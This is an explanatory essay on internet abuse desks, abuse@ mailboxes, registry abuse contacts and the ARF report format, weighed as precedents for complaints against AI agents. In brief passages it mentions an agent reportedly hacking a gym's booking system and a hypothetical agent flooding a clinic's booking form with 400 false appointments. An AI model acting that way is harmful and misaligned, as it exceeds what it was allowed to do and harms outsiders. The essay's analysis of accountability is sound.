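# Network abuse desks and standard abuse reports as precedents for complaints about AI agents

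## What is an abuse desk, and why compare it with complaints about AI agents?

An abuse desk is the staff and systems a network operator uses to receive and act on complaints about its customers or machines. A network operator here means any company that provides internet access, hosting, cloud or mail service and can restrict a customer who causes harm. Since the 1990s, people who received spam or whose computers were attacked have written to these desks, usually at an address that starts with abuse@. *Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions* (Crocker, 1997) set aside that mailbox name for "Inappropriate public behaviour".

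It has never been obvious where in a company the abuse desk belongs. Crocker listed its mailbox under customer relations, while RIPE's *Anti Abuse Training Webinar Slides*, training material from a body of mainly European network operators, place it in security operations. Neither category fits the people who complain. The sender of an abuse report "is rarely a paying customer", as one participant wrote on a RIPE mailing list in 2021. MAAWG's *Abuse Desk Common Practices* (2007), an industry anti-abuse group's collection of its members' practices on messaging abuse, describes the desk as one of the few parts of a company that deal with non-customers.

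Someone harmed by an AI agent is now in much the same position. An agent can send a stranger messages or fill in a stranger's web form, and the stranger usually has no account with whoever runs the agent. Network operators have handled complaints like these, well and badly, for about thirty years, so it makes sense to ask how much of their practice would carry over.

### Addresses, domains and headers

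Every machine that exchanges data over the internet uses an IP address, a number such as 203.0.113.45. Five regional internet registries, including ARIN for North America and RIPE NCC for Europe, allocate these numbers in blocks and publish who holds each block, so anyone can look up the company behind an address. That company assigns individual addresses to its customers. Some customers keep the same address for years, but many home connections get temporary addresses from a shared pool. In those cases, the public record identifies only the company, and its private logs are needed to identify the customer.

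A domain, such as example.com, is a name that people use in place of an IP address. The domain name system translates the domain into the address, and whoever controls the domain can point it at a new address within minutes.

An email has a body and a header. Mail programs show only the header's From, To, Date and Subject lines, which the sender can fill with anything. They hide its diagnostic lines, including several that begin with "Received". *Complaint Feedback Loop Operational Recommendations* (Falk, 2011) explains that each mail server that handles the message adds a "Received" line above the earlier ones, so the lines show the route from bottom to top. A spammer can invent the lower ones. The recipient can trust the line that their own mail provider added when the message arrived, because it records the IP address of the machine that connected. Falk classes that address as hard to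 forge, since a machine that gave a false one would not receive the replies it needs to complete the delivery.

### One complaint, from inbox to suspension

Suppose a retired teacher finds an advertisement for cheap pills in her inbox. She opens the full header, finds 203.0.113.45 in the line her own mail provider added, looks the number up at the registry and learns that it belongs to a backbone provider, a company that runs long-distance lines and sells capacity to smaller internet providers. She forwards the message, header and all, to that company's abuse address. (Most people would not get this far. Most providers need the full header to investigate, according to MAAWG, and relatively few internet users know that or know how to supply it.)

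DiPace's *Network Abuse*, from around 2001, gives an inside account of the abuse desk at Genuity, an American backbone provider. In-house software would sort the teacher's complaint by topic, group it with others about the same advertisement and give it a ticket number. A member of staff would then read the header and check the message against the acceptable use policy, the rules of conduct that every Genuity contract required customers to follow. The sender's IP address often came from a dial-up pool shared by several internet providers, so staff could not tell from the registry entry whose user had sent the message. Genuity's login records showed which provider's user had held the address at that moment.

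Genuity still could not shut the spammer's account, because the spammer subscribed through a provider that bought capacity from Genuity. Each contract in that chain passed on the acceptable use policy, and complaints had to follow the same path. Genuity's abuse desk would notify the provider, and the provider would suspend its customer. If the provider did nothing, it could expect the desk to point out the clause it was breaking. Genuity's lawyers would then review the provider's contract, which could lead to disconnection.

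The teacher would learn very little of this, because a privacy clause in every contract stopped the desk from telling her who the spammer was. The spammer would almost always sign up again, sometimes with the same provider, and carry on spamming from the same range of addresses. DiPace writes that most complainants therefore believed the desk had done nothing.

Her complaint had to get through five steps, and so does any other of its kind, whatever the harm:

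1. Find the responsible party. Here that took a public registry, one company's private login records and a second company's customer list.
2. Describe the harm. For spam this is easy, since Falk defines it as any message the recipient chooses to complain about, regardless of what the sender intended. Other harms are harder to put into words. DiPace received many alarmed reports from owners of home firewalls, on a setting labelled "paranoid", about traffic that threatened nobody.
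3. Prove it. A spam recipient already holds the evidence, because the header came with the message.
4. Get it acted on. Someone with power over the account has to use it, and abuse desks, MAAWG reported, rarely have enough staff for the thousands of complaints that come in each day.
5. Learn the outcome. Even where a mail provider has a standing arrangement to pass on every click of its "report spam" button, Falk says it is rare for anyone to get back to the person who clicked.

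### What an AI agent is, and who controls it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages or using websites, with limited human direction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which interact only with their users, and from ordinary software, which needs exact instructions. An agent also interacts with the outside world, for instance with a flight-booking site, and can work from a loose instruction such as "Get me an appointment this week."

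Such products are already common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent ones as of the end of 2025. Developers advertised seven of them for tasks like filling in forms, ordering and booking.

Up to four parties may have some control over what an agent does. The user sets the task, the agent operator runs the agent and can stop it, the model developer trained the underlying model, and the host supplies the machines it runs on. Sometimes one company holds most of these roles. OpenAI, for example, supplies both the model and the software around it for ChatGPT Agent. A hobbyist who runs agent software on a laptop is user, operator and host at once. Business products tend to split the roles. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets its customers configure agents that run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues describe the result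 as a joint product in which neither the platform nor the business customer fully controls, or can see, what the other contributed. The roles were also split in a consumer case in 2026, when an agent reportedly removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* mentions a user, the OpenClaw software, Anthropic as the company behind the agent, and a separate developer of the booking system.

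The European Union's AI Act similarly distinguishes between providers of general-purpose models, providers of the systems built on them, and "deployers", who use a system under their own authority. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that several layers of the Act may apply to a single agent at once. These overlapping duties do not give a complainant a single party to write to, though they may be good for the public in the long run. Because an agent plans, delegates and revises as it works, it becomes harder to establish who controlled any one decision, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026). The parties also have not settled who should be held responsible. A United States Senate bill of October 2026 could make both builders and business users liable when agents hack something, while one large provider's terms make the business customer responsible for the AI's mistakes,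 as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) sets out.

### A clinic with a full diary

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent fills in the booking form on a small clinic's website about 400 times over one weekend, using made-up names. On Monday morning, real patients can't find a free appointment for the next three weeks. The staff can see that the schedule is full and that nobody answers the phone numbers on the bookings, but they don't know that an AI agent was responsible.

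The setting is plausible. *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nabile Safdar, Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer, expects patients' agents to turn up in appointment scheduling and thinks health systems must either block them or build their own. To block these agents, a clinic must be able to recognise them.

The clinic gets stuck at the first of the five steps. For every booking, its web server has logged an IP address and a user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or other program uses to identify itself. Only seven of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined publish stable strings and address ranges that a website could check its log against. Six explicitly use strings like those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so that their traffic resembles a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signs each request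 cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where the request came from.

With luck, the clinic's log points to a named company. Otherwise, the clinic has only an IP address. The registry may show that the address belongs to a cloud host, whose customer could be an agent operator serving thousands of users from the same few machines. Or it may belong to a broadband company, so that the bookings look as if they came from someone's home. Chan and colleagues warn that IP addresses may not reliably identify an "agent instance", the running copy that serves a particular user, because addresses change and several people can share one. A spam complaint could be traced from the address through a chain of contracts to the sender's account, but for an agent the chain may end at a machine, with the person who set the task somewhere else. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that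 investigators need to know which system acted and under whose authority. The identity schemes that might tell them are still at an early stage.

Suppose the clinic gets past this, perhaps because someone at the cloud host is helpful. The second step is easy, since a receptionist can describe 400 false bookings in a sentence. But the clinic would have trouble proving its complaint, which the teacher with her spam did not. The log shows when the bookings arrived, but not whether an agent made them or whether the user asked for 400 appointments or one. Only the user, the agent operator or the model developer would have any record of that.

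The clinic may struggle to get anyone to act, because control of the agent is split. The user can call off the task, the operator can shut the agent down, the developer may be able to cut off its access to the model, and the host can close the account, so each can refer the clinic to another. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index have a documented way to pause or stop them, but only the agents' own users can use it. If the clinic doesn't complain, the company that runs the agent may never learn of the problem, because an agent's effects on outsiders can be invisible to those who deploy it, as Chan and colleagues note. At the fifth step, the clinic has no more right to an answer than the teacher had.

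### How far the comparison goes

The teacher and the clinic are each asking a company they have no contract with to restrain its own customer or system. The company has the records and can shut off that customer or system. It also bears the cost of investigating the complaint and may lose a paying customer if the complaint is right, while most of the benefit goes to someone who pays it nothing.

The same remedies may not work for complaints about AI agents. A network that ignores abuse reports risks having other networks filter its traffic, which RIPE's training slides give as a reason to answer. But a clinic that blocked all traffic from a large broadband company would also block its own patients.

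It is also unclear how much the complaints achieved. Spammers on Genuity's network could open accounts faster than the desk could get them closed, which DiPace calls a losing battle. A filter on port 25, the numbered channel that carries mail to a mail server, cut the number of complaints dramatically. It forced dial-up users to send mail through their own provider's servers, where staff would notice a flood. Complaints probably helped here too, since the desk started with the customers whose networks suffered the worst abuse and identified them partly through complaints. But the filter worked because outgoing mail had its own port, and it didn't stop spam that users sent through web-based mail. An AI agent that fills in a clinic's booking form also uses the web, over the same ports as patients, so blocking those ports would block the patients too.

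## How does a complainant find and reach the responsible network?

The retired teacher could complain to the backbone provider because it had an abuse address she could find. Complainants can find such addresses because a 1997 standard fixes the name of the complaints mailbox at any domain, and the regional internet registries publish an abuse contact for most blocks of IP addresses. Both arrangements are much better at delivering a complaint than at getting it to someone who can stop the harm.

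### The abuse@ mailbox

RFC 2142, the standard in which Crocker reserved the name abuse@, began as a draft by another engineer, Paul Vixie. (RFCs, or Requests for Comments, are the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish their standards.) A month after RFC 2142 came out, Crocker (1997), in *RFC for well-known admin email addresses?*, told network operators on a mailing list that Vixie had tired of waiting for the standards process and that the text had sat in a queue for about eight months. Crocker rearranged the draft and cut some mailbox names that, as far as he knew, few networks supported. The published standard mostly listed names already in use.

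A company doesn't need every mailbox on the list, but it must support the one for each service it offers, and the mail must reach someone suited to the role. For example, a company needs webmaster@ if it runs a web server and postmaster@ if it runs a mail server. ABUSE isn't tied to any one protocol. Crocker listed it with the network operations addresses, which are meant to give "recourse" to customers, providers and others who have trouble with the company's internet service. The teacher is one of these "others". The entry describes abuse only as "Inappropriate public behaviour", so each company decides what counts.

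A mailbox such as abuse@ has to exist only at the organisation's main domain. If a spammer uses a machine called shell1.company.com, abuse@company.com must work, so the complainant needn't know how the company names its machines.

Crocker also foresaw that once every company used the same mailbox names, anyone who wanted to flood a mailbox with junk would know where to send it.

The standard doesn't cover what happens after a complaint is delivered. It sets no deadline for a reply, doesn't require the company to investigate or to restrain a customer, and has no penalty for a company without an abuse mailbox. Crocker came closest to imposing a duty to answer when he called automatic acknowledgements "usually helpful", but he warned that two mail robots could acknowledge each other in a loop.

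### From an IP address to an abuse contact

The mailbox name only helps a complainant who has a domain to put after the @ sign. The clinic with the false bookings had only the IP addresses in its server log. A spam recipient sees a domain in the From line, but if it is forged, writing to abuse@ at that domain reaches a company that had nothing to do with the message. A reverse lookup in the domain name system can turn an IP address into a name, but only where the network has set this up.

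So the complainant has to ask a registry, using one of two protocols. WHOIS, the older one, returns plain text. RDAP, the Registration Data Access Protocol, returns structured data that software can read. Ipregistry's *The Abuse Contact for an IP Address Is Often Nobody's Job* (2026), an article by a company that sells IP address data, works through examples from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry.

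The lookup is simple when everything is in order. A query to APNIC's RDAP server for 180.243.1.1, an Indonesian address, returns a list of contacts and their roles. The complainant copies the email address of the contact whose role is "abuse". A remark gives the date APNIC last validated that email address, in this case 19 June 2026.

The lookup for 120.182.119.229 goes less well. The address belongs to a block for mobile customers of Indosat, another Indonesian company, and nobody has updated the record since June 2009. RDAP returns a technical and an administrative contact but none for abuse. When the abuse entry is missing, APNIC's WHOIS server substitutes another contact, and here it lists the administrative one, a hostmaster, as the abuse contact. A third email address, the only one that names an abuse desk, is in a free-text remark that automated tools don't read.

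Some failures have more trivial causes. For a Tencent Cloud block, RDAP returned an empty abuse contact, apparently because one record gave a name in capitals and another didn't. WHOIS returned the right mailbox. Ipregistry recommends trying RDAP first, then WHOIS, then the national registry's own database if there is one, and reading the remarks by hand. This routine is sensible for someone who maintains a blocklist, but a complainant without a technical background is unlikely to follow it.

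### Choosing between several addresses

A lookup can easily produce three or four plausible contacts. A later standard, *Creation and Use of Email Feedback Reports* (RFC 6650; Falk and Kucherawy, 2012), advises sending reports to those who are "responsible for the messages and able to do something about them".

For an individual, the best course is usually not to write to the network at all. Falk and Kucherawy want the mail program to pass the complaint to the user's own mailbox provider, which then sends a report on the user's behalf. The provider can track complaints in one place and train its filters on them. (They admit that no standard way exists for a mail program to do this.)

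A provider or other organisation that reports directly should not send its report to networks that merely carried the traffic. Good addresses to use are the abuse address in the WHOIS record for the IP address, the abuse address for the domain found by a reverse lookup, and abuse@ at related domains. The report should go only to email addresses clearly meant for abuse reports, which would rule out Indosat's hostmaster address.

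Email authentication can help identify the right domain. With DKIM, a domain signs mail cryptographically, so the recipient knows that the domain took some responsibility for the message. But the signing domain may belong to the author rather than the company that sent the mail, or to the spammer. SPF lets a domain publish which machines may send its mail. If a message fails that check, Falk and Kucherawy advise against reporting it to the domain in the return address, because there is no good reason to think the domain's owner was involved.

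They also advise against sending a report to the abuser, unless the abuser is known to respond. Such a report usually achieves nothing and may reveal information about the complainant, such as the fact that someone reads mail at the address the spammer tried. This advice can be hard to follow because a customer with its own block of addresses may also be the registered abuse contact for that block. If that customer is the spammer, a complainant who correctly follows the registry record will send the report to the spammer.

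### How the registries check their contacts

Published contacts can be wrong from the start or go out of date when an employee leaves, so the registries have started checking them. RIPE NCC and APNIC use quite different methods.

In 2012 the RIPE community, which makes the policy that RIPE NCC carries out, required holders of address space to publish an abuse contact, but it made no provision for checking these contacts. *Regular abuse-c validation*, which Hervé Clément of Orange and Sara Marcolla of Europol presented at a RIPE meeting in 2018, reports RIPE NCC's estimate that about 10% to 25% of its 70,000 distinct abuse email addresses seemed technically incorrect. The estimate leaves out working mailboxes that nobody reads.

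CERT-Bund, the German government's computer emergency team, sends reports as part of its work and ran into the same problem. In *Decision on Proposal 2017-02*, Thomas Hungenberg of CERT-Bund told RIPE's anti-abuse mailing list that his team had dealt with more than 40 invalid contacts in three months for German holders alone (Hungenberg, 2018). Most of the messages had bounced with the error "user unknown".

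To remedy this, Proposal 2017-02 gave RIPE NCC a mandate to validate every abuse contact at least once a year and follow up on the bad ones. The community accepted the proposal in June 2018, and RIPE NCC finished implementing it in October 2019, according to RIPE's *Regular abuse-c Validation* (2017). *The RIPE NCC's Understanding* (Schmidt, 2018) described an automated test that checks the email address's syntax, its domain and the configuration of its mail server without sending an email. If that is all the test does, it could pass an address whose user left years ago, which is the failure Hungenberg repeatedly encountered.

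Jordi Palet Martínez, a consultant, sought a stricter check with proposal 2019-04. According to its summary (RIPE, 2019), the existing check did not show whether a mailbox accepted new messages or whether anyone monitored it, so some holders could pass with a fake or unresponsive mailbox. The proposal failed, and in October 2020 the chairs of RIPE's working groups turned down an appeal.

Palet Martínez had more success at APNIC, where an abuse contact had been mandatory since November 2010 and where he and Aftab Siddiqui proposed prop-125. In *Validation of "abuse-mailbox" and other IRT emails*, Palet Martínez and Siddiqui (2018) wrote that many records held contacts that were out of date, inaccurate, non-existent or unmonitored. Under the rule that followed, APNIC emails each contact at least every six months, and a human has to complete the validation. According to APNIC's *prop-125 implementation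 update*, the aim is to show that a person monitors the mailbox and responds to legitimate reports. APNIC's *about prop-125 Implementation update* (2020) suggested cutting the checks to one a year, but the six-month interval still stands.

APNIC gives the holder 15 days to complete the check. If the contact is still invalid 30 days after failing, APNIC limits the holder's access to MyAPNIC, its members' portal. *Align implementation of Prop-125 in APNIC Policy (APNIC-127)* (Kwan, 2026), a proposal to tidy up the rules, describes these terms. LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, also validates contacts twice a year and can take address space away from a holder that persistently fails.

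Most of APNIC's checks seem to happen on time. Ipregistry found 47 distinct contacts with a validation date, and only four of those dates were more than six months old. The oldest, at 636 days, was for the contact of Japan's national registry.

A pass at RIPE NCC is evidence that mail could be delivered. A pass at APNIC is better, because it is evidence that somebody dealt with an email from the registry during the past six months. But an operator has a good reason to answer the registry, since access to its account depends on it, and it can pass every time while ignoring everyone else's mail.

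### A valid contact at the wrong company

Sometimes the person who reads the mailbox can't do anything about a complaint. One reason is that a company with a large block of addresses often passes parts of it to other companies (registries call this sub-allocation), which may pass smaller parts on again. Genuity's dial-up pool posed the same problem.

APNIC receives complaints about contacts that don't respond or don't work, and a significant share of them concern sub-allocated space, according to Yu and Kwan (2026), in *Operational Accountability for Abuse Contacts in Sub-Allocated Address Space*. They give no figure. None of the five registries, they write, has a policy on whether the contact for such space is in a position to act. They proposed one, known as prop-171. The company that passes addresses on would have to ensure "a reliable operational path" from the registered contact to whoever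 can investigate and resolve the report. It could do this in one of three ways:

- let the downstream company run the registered contact itself
- keep a central abuse desk that identifies the right customer and forwards the report
- make some other arrangement that gets legitimate reports through without undue delay.

The proposal is modest, since it would not require upstream companies to publish their customers' details or give APNIC any enforcement power. The first option is also hard to reconcile with the advice not to write to the abuser. The downstream company is the right place for the complaint if it is a careless host, but the complainant would do better to write to the upstream provider if the company is a front for spammers.

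APNIC's Secretariat was unenthusiastic about Yu and Kwan's proposal. It noted that members can already register separate contacts for their customers, and that the public can already report contacts that don't respond. It also pointed out that the proposal set no minimum size for a sub-allocation, so a large company might need contacts for very small slices of its network. Its main difficulty was with the phrase "reliable operational path". Somebody would have to decide what that meant, and if APNIC had to do it, it could end up reviewing other companies' forwarding arrangements.

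APNIC (2026) put the proposal on the agenda for its open policy meeting of 10 September, where it did not reach consensus. APNIC's *Report* (2026) lists it among three proposals that went back to the mailing list for more discussion. The chairs didn't call for consensus on prop-172, a companion proposal that would have given APNIC its first definition of internet abuse.

How often does the contact lead to the wrong place? Ipregistry tried to measure this in August 2026. It drew 260 APNIC addresses at random, giving larger blocks more weight, and looked each one up through RDAP:

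| Where the abuse contact led | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own desk | 145 | 55.8% |
| A national registry | 90 | 34.6% |
| No abuse contact | 19 | 7.3% |
| An empty entry | 6 | 2.3% |

The national registries in the second row hand out addresses within one country, such as South Korea or Japan. Like APNIC, they can't disconnect a broadband customer.

This is a small, unreviewed count by a vendor with a product to sell. Sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way. Nearly three quarters of the draws fell in China, Japan and South Korea, so the count is weak evidence about the rest of the region. It may understate how many addresses have a working contact, because Ipregistry used only RDAP, and its own examples include addresses where WHOIS gave a working contact that RDAP had missed. It may also overstate how many contacts belong to the operator, because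 Ipregistry appears to have treated every contact outside the national registries as the operator's own, which would include upstream providers that only forward complaints. The count shows that a valid contact at the wrong organisation is common enough to matter, but it can't give a reliable rate.

Two surveys from Virginia Tech may provide better evidence, one for people who send abuse reports and one for people who receive them. Weitong Li, a researcher there, invited members of a North American network operators' mailing list to fill them in in April 2026. The response was mixed. One subscriber told him to look up 100 random addresses in WHOIS, saying he would find hardly any useful contacts. Another, Randy Bush, posted a RIPE record that listed blackhole@bogus.com as the abuse mailbox.

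The surveys are a small part of the larger study described in Li (2026), *Survey on IP Address Abuse Reporting Practices and Managements*. That study includes honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks) and a randomised experiment across several thousand reports. It would compare how well reports work by recipient, registry, type of network and how the sender follows up. This is the right design for the question, because operators who get a report by chance can be compared fairly with those who don't. Li gave no results at the time. He had discarded the earlier survey answers and just reopened the surveys after subscribers objected that the first invitation didn't properly identify the researchers.

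Bush's own network gets a message or two a month about its research traffic and replies to them, regardless of how its registry records look. So a strange registry entry doesn't prove that nobody answers messages.

### Mailboxes or web forms

Even when a complainant finds the right company's abuse address, nobody may be reading the mail sent there. In July 2026 Max Grobecker, who works for a provider and both sends and receives abuse reports, wrote to RIPE's security mailing list that this was happening to him more and more often. When he emailed a provider's registered abuse mailbox, he would get an automatic reply saying that it was not monitored and that he should use a form on the provider's website.

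Grobecker (2026) objects to these forms in *Abuse mailboxes are increasingly no longer monitored*, partly because they are tedious. Some have more than 20 fields, and some accept reports of only particular kinds of abuse. He might have 20 or 30 phishing emails to report in a day, across 30 different forms. The greater problem is that forms built for human visitors disrupt automation, whereas software can send a thousand reports by email in a standard format and the receiving company's software can sort them. Each company's form is also different, so anyone who wants to automate reports has to write a separate tool for every provider.

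Operators also have a reasonable argument for using forms, and Grobecker accepted much of it. He called the amount of spam that arrives at abuse mailboxes "hilariously large", a problem Crocker had warned of in 1997. A form with a captcha, a puzzle meant to stop automated senders, keeps most of that spam out. It can also require the information the desk needs, such as the full header, before the complainant can continue. For someone with one message to report, filling in a form may be easier than working out what to write.

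This argument had already come up in May 2020, when RIPE's working group discussed proposal 2019-04. Michele Neylon of Blacknight, an Irish hosting company, objected that larger providers already used forms and that nobody could oblige them to change just because email was easier for the sender. Carlos Friaças, from a computer security incident response team, answered that forms don't suit automation (minutes, RIPE 2020). Forms do save the operator work, but they shift it to complainants, especially those with the most to report.

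RIPE NCC's annual check does not help settle this. The test described in 2018 sends no email, so it would not trigger the automatic reply that annoyed Grobecker, and a mailbox that turns away every complainant would pass.

Grobecker suggested a third route, a standard web interface through which providers could send each other signed reports. Recipients could verify who had sent a report and filter out senders of worthless ones. This would work well enough for providers but do little for the teacher. Others on the list doubted that it would help even providers. Michael Duffy, writing from a security operations team's point of view, thought a company that ignores its mailbox would ignore the new queue too. Denis Walker wanted to leave the delivery method alone and threaten persistent offenders with the loss of their registration.

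Since 2020, LACNIC has required its members to accept manual and automated reports by email and has barred them from requiring a form. In August 2026 Kwan proposed much the same rule for APNIC in prop-174. It would let a company offer a form as well as a mailbox, but not instead of one. The mailbox would have to accept plain text, common attachments and structured formats such as XARF, which software can read. Companies could still use ordinary spam filters, limit volume and process reports automatically, as long as they didn't systematically block or ignore legitimate reports.

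This seems the fairest division of the work, since people with a single complaint can use the form and those with hundreds can use the mailbox. Kwan's proposal stayed on the mailing list and did not go to the September meeting. He concedes that APNIC would find it hard to audit whether anyone reads the mail and would have to rely mostly on complaints.

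## What does a standard email abuse report contain?

A standard email abuse report, in what is called the Abuse Reporting Format (ARF), contains an explanation for people, a list of fields for software, and a copy of the message that someone complained about. The format makes complaints much easier to process, but the abuse desk still has to work out whether a complaint is true.

### Why operators wanted a common format

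In the early 2000s, operators sent abuse reports in their own formats, so a desk that wanted to process reports automatically had to write separate software for each sender. Large desks could hardly read every report by hand. In August 2005, Christopher Morrow of the American telecoms company MCI told NANOG (2005), a mailing list for North American network operators, that MCI received more than 800,000 complaints a month, quite a few of them useless. He wanted complaints to contain complete information in a form that a script could read.

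Another subscriber pointed him to a draft by Yakov Shafranovich. On the ASRG mailing list (2004), run by a spam research group, Shafranovich had argued that a format for spam messages alone would be easy and could resemble the notice a mail server sends when it can't deliver a message. A format that also covered IP addresses, web links and domains would be much more work and would need different people. Another participant saw no great problem with adding these as sub-types. Shafranovich's draft covered only email. A later format, XARF, took on the wider scope.

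The draft, Shafranovich's *An Extensible Format for Email Feedback Reports* (2005), already had ARF's three parts. According to ShafTek's *New IETF WG for ARF*, a post on his website, an informal mailing list then worked on the text for several years. Meanwhile, large providers started using ARF. Shafranovich names AOL, then Yahoo and Microsoft. Under his article *ARF is Now an IETF Standard* (Levine, 2010), John Levine, who became a co-author, lists AOL, Comcast, Yahoo, Roadrunner and just about everyone else except Hotmail. The two accounts disagree about Microsoft, which owned Hotmail, but either way ARF was in wide use before it became a standard.

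The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group for ARF in 2010. The group was created to codify the format because it was already popular, according to its charter, which is printed in the IETF's proceedings (IETF, 2011). The group mostly removed options from the format. A 2009 draft by Shafranovich, Levine and Kucherawy listed eight types of report, including one for asking to leave a mailing list, and the published standard kept four. Levine writes that the options they cut had seemed useful five years earlier but that nobody used them in practice.

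The result was RFC 5965, *An Extensible Format for Email Feedback Reports* (Shafranovich, Levine and Kucherawy, 2010).

### Three parts in one email

An ARF report is an ordinary email, built much like one with two attachments. It must contain all three of these parts:

- **Text:** a short explanation in plain language, which any mail program can display.
- **Fields:** lines that each give a name and a value, such as "Source-IP: 192.0.2.1", for software to read.
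- **Original message:** either the whole message that prompted the complaint or its complete header.

Shafranovich and colleagues recommend sending the whole message unchanged, because changes can hinder the recipient's investigation. They also want the report to keep the original subject line, adding only a prefix such as "FW:". Many small operators handle complaints in an ordinary mail program and sort them by subject, so keeping the subject line helps desks that have no ARF software.

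The parts of a report may conflict. For example, the text might give 192.0.2.1 as the source of a message whose header shows that it came from 192.0.2.7. The desk should rely first on the original message, which the standard treats as the primary evidence, and then on the fields. It should disregard the text wherever it conflicts with either.

This order makes sense because of what a desk can check. The fields contain whatever the reporter asserts or has worked out, and Shafranovich and colleagues tell recipients never to assume these assertions are accurate. The original message has a "Received" line and usually a Message-ID, a label that identifies that one email. The network it supposedly came from can look for both in its own mail logs. Someone could also invent the message, but it would have to match logs that outsiders normally can't see.

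### Reading a sample report

The standard includes a sample report about a message with the subject "Earn money", which a user at example.com received from a mail server at example.net. The server's address is 192.0.2.1, one of a block that engineers set aside for use in examples. Here is a shortened version with the text reworded. (The published sample puts 8 March 2005 on a Thursday, but it was a Tuesday.)

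```
To: abuse@example.net
From: abusedesk@example.com
Subject: FW: Earn money

TEXT
One of our users has complained about an email that
reached us from 192.0.2.1 on 8 March 2005.

FIELDS
Feedback-Type: abuse
Version: 1
User-Agent: SomeGenerator/1.0
Source-IP: 192.0.2.1
Arrival-Date: Tue, 8 Mar 2005 14:00:00 -0400
Reported-Domain: example.net
Original-Mail-From: <somespammer@example.net>

ORIGINAL MESSAGE
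Received: from mailserver.example.net (192.0.2.1)
  by example.com; Tue, 8 Mar 2005 14:00:00 -0400
Subject: Earn money
From: <somespammer@example.net>

Spam Spam Spam
```

Only Feedback-Type, User-Agent and Version are compulsory. None of them identifies the sender of the spam, so a report with only these fields depends entirely on the original message. The optional fields save the desk from having to extract the same facts from the header. The abuse desk at example.net could use them as follows:

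| Field | What it holds | What the desk can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback-Type | The kind of complaint | Sort the report into the right queue |
| User-Agent | The program that wrote the report | Trace a fault in that program, and otherwise ignore the field |
| Version | The version of ARF | Apply the right rules for reading the report |
| Source-IP | The address that delivered the message | Check that the address is its own and look up the customer |
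| Arrival-Date | When the reporter's mail server received the message | Find out who held the address at that moment |
| Original-Mail-From | The return address given during delivery | Compare it with the customer's account, although a spammer can forge it |
| Reported-Domain | A domain the reporter considers relevant | Take it as a hint about whom to investigate |
| Incidents | How many similar events the report covers | Judge the size of the problem |

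The sample has no Incidents field, which means that it covers a single event.

Levine uses a script to process the abuse reports he receives for his own small mail system, nearly all of which concern mailing lists. The script reads the report and the enclosed message, and if the message came from a list, it creates a request to remove the complainant from the list. It passes anything else to Levine, who decides what to do, if anything.

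Reported-Domain is harder to automate because the standard doesn't specify how a reporter should choose the domain. One provider might name the domain in the From line, and another the domain of a link in the message. Alessandro Vesely, a mail software developer who commented on Levine's article, complained that the standard had even standardised such ambiguities. He pointed out that MAAWG still advised desks to use different programs for reports from different providers, based on what each provider had agreed to put in each field. ARF solved only part of the original problem, because a desk could read every report with the same software but still had to know who had written a report to be sure what some fields meant.

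### Adding fields without breaking old software

ARF can gain new fields and feedback types without a new edition of the standard. IANA, which maintains the internet's official lists of names and numbers, keeps a public registry of each. Every new entry needs a published specification that explains it. New fields must be optional, and software must ignore any field or type it doesn't support. A reporter can therefore use a new field at once, and a desk with older software can still read the rest of the report.

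The first ARF fields did not include the source port, the number the customer's side used for a connection. Providers increasingly needed it because many of them let hundreds of customers share one IP address, so an address and a time no longer identify a customer. On Light Blue Touchpaper, a security blog from the University of Cambridge, Richard Clayton explained that a provider with such a network couldn't do any tracing without the source port. He had raised the omission with ARF's developers at an industry meeting in early 2012. That July, *Source Ports in Abuse Reporting Format (ARF) Reports* (Clayton and Kucherawy, 2012) added a Source-Port field. Levine reported in the IETF's *Protocol Action*, the notice of the document's approval, that he had added the field to his reporting scripts in about 15 minutes.

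Renaming a field caused more trouble. The 2005 draft used Received-Date for the time a message arrived, but by 2009 the draft had renamed it Arrival-Date, and the final standard kept the new name. In October 2010, two months after the standard came out, Anthony Edwards warned readers of Levine's article that every reporter except Abusix, a company that runs spam traps, still seemed to use the old name. A script that looked only for the new name would miss the date, because it must ignore any field it doesn't know. Shafranovich and colleagues had told desks to accept either name but to treat a report with both as malformed, because an attacker could put a different date in each to confuse the software.

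The standard registered 13 fields in 2010, and IANA's *Messaging Abuse Reporting Format (MARF) Parameters* (2010), last updated in May 2026, lists 25. Eleven of the 12 new fields belong to reports that help domain owners find faults in their own systems when messages fail an authentication check. The only new field for complaints about abuse is Source-Port.

The feedback types have seen even less use. In RFC 6650, their 2012 guidance on using ARF, Falk and Kucherawy counted five registered types and gave advice on only two, "abuse" and "auth-failure". They left out "fraud", "other" and "not-spam" as too new or too rarely used. Their count missed "virus", which had been in the registry since 2010. They advised reporters to use "abuse" for complaints, since a desk might treat every type alike. A desk that wants to handle phishing before ordinary spam may therefore have to look at the enclosed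 messages.

### Forged reports

Anyone can forge an ARF report, since it is only an email. A company's rival could send the company's network provider a few hundred invented complaints and hope that a script suspends the company's account. Shafranovich and colleagues warn that any of the three parts may be false, including the enclosed message, and that there is "no substantial security" around what a report contains.

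Shafranovich and colleagues suggest that a desk check who sent a report before it lets software act on it. DKIM and SPF can help with this, as they do with spam. S/MIME gives the strongest assurance, but the two sides must exchange keys first, and software built for plain ARF reports may not handle the signed message correctly. They leave the choice to each desk. The standard does not cover where to send reports, how to validate their contents, or how senders and recipients come to trust each other. Their 2009 draft stated outright that recipients act entirely at their own discretion.

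Authentication can show that a report came from a particular mailbox provider, but the provider may have been fooled. Falk and Kucherawy explain that if a provider lets users submit a copy of the offending message, a malicious user can submit a message that never arrived. The provider then sends a false complaint in a report that passes authentication. This attack is harder if the user's mail program instead points to a message already stored on the provider's server, because the provider can see what it received.

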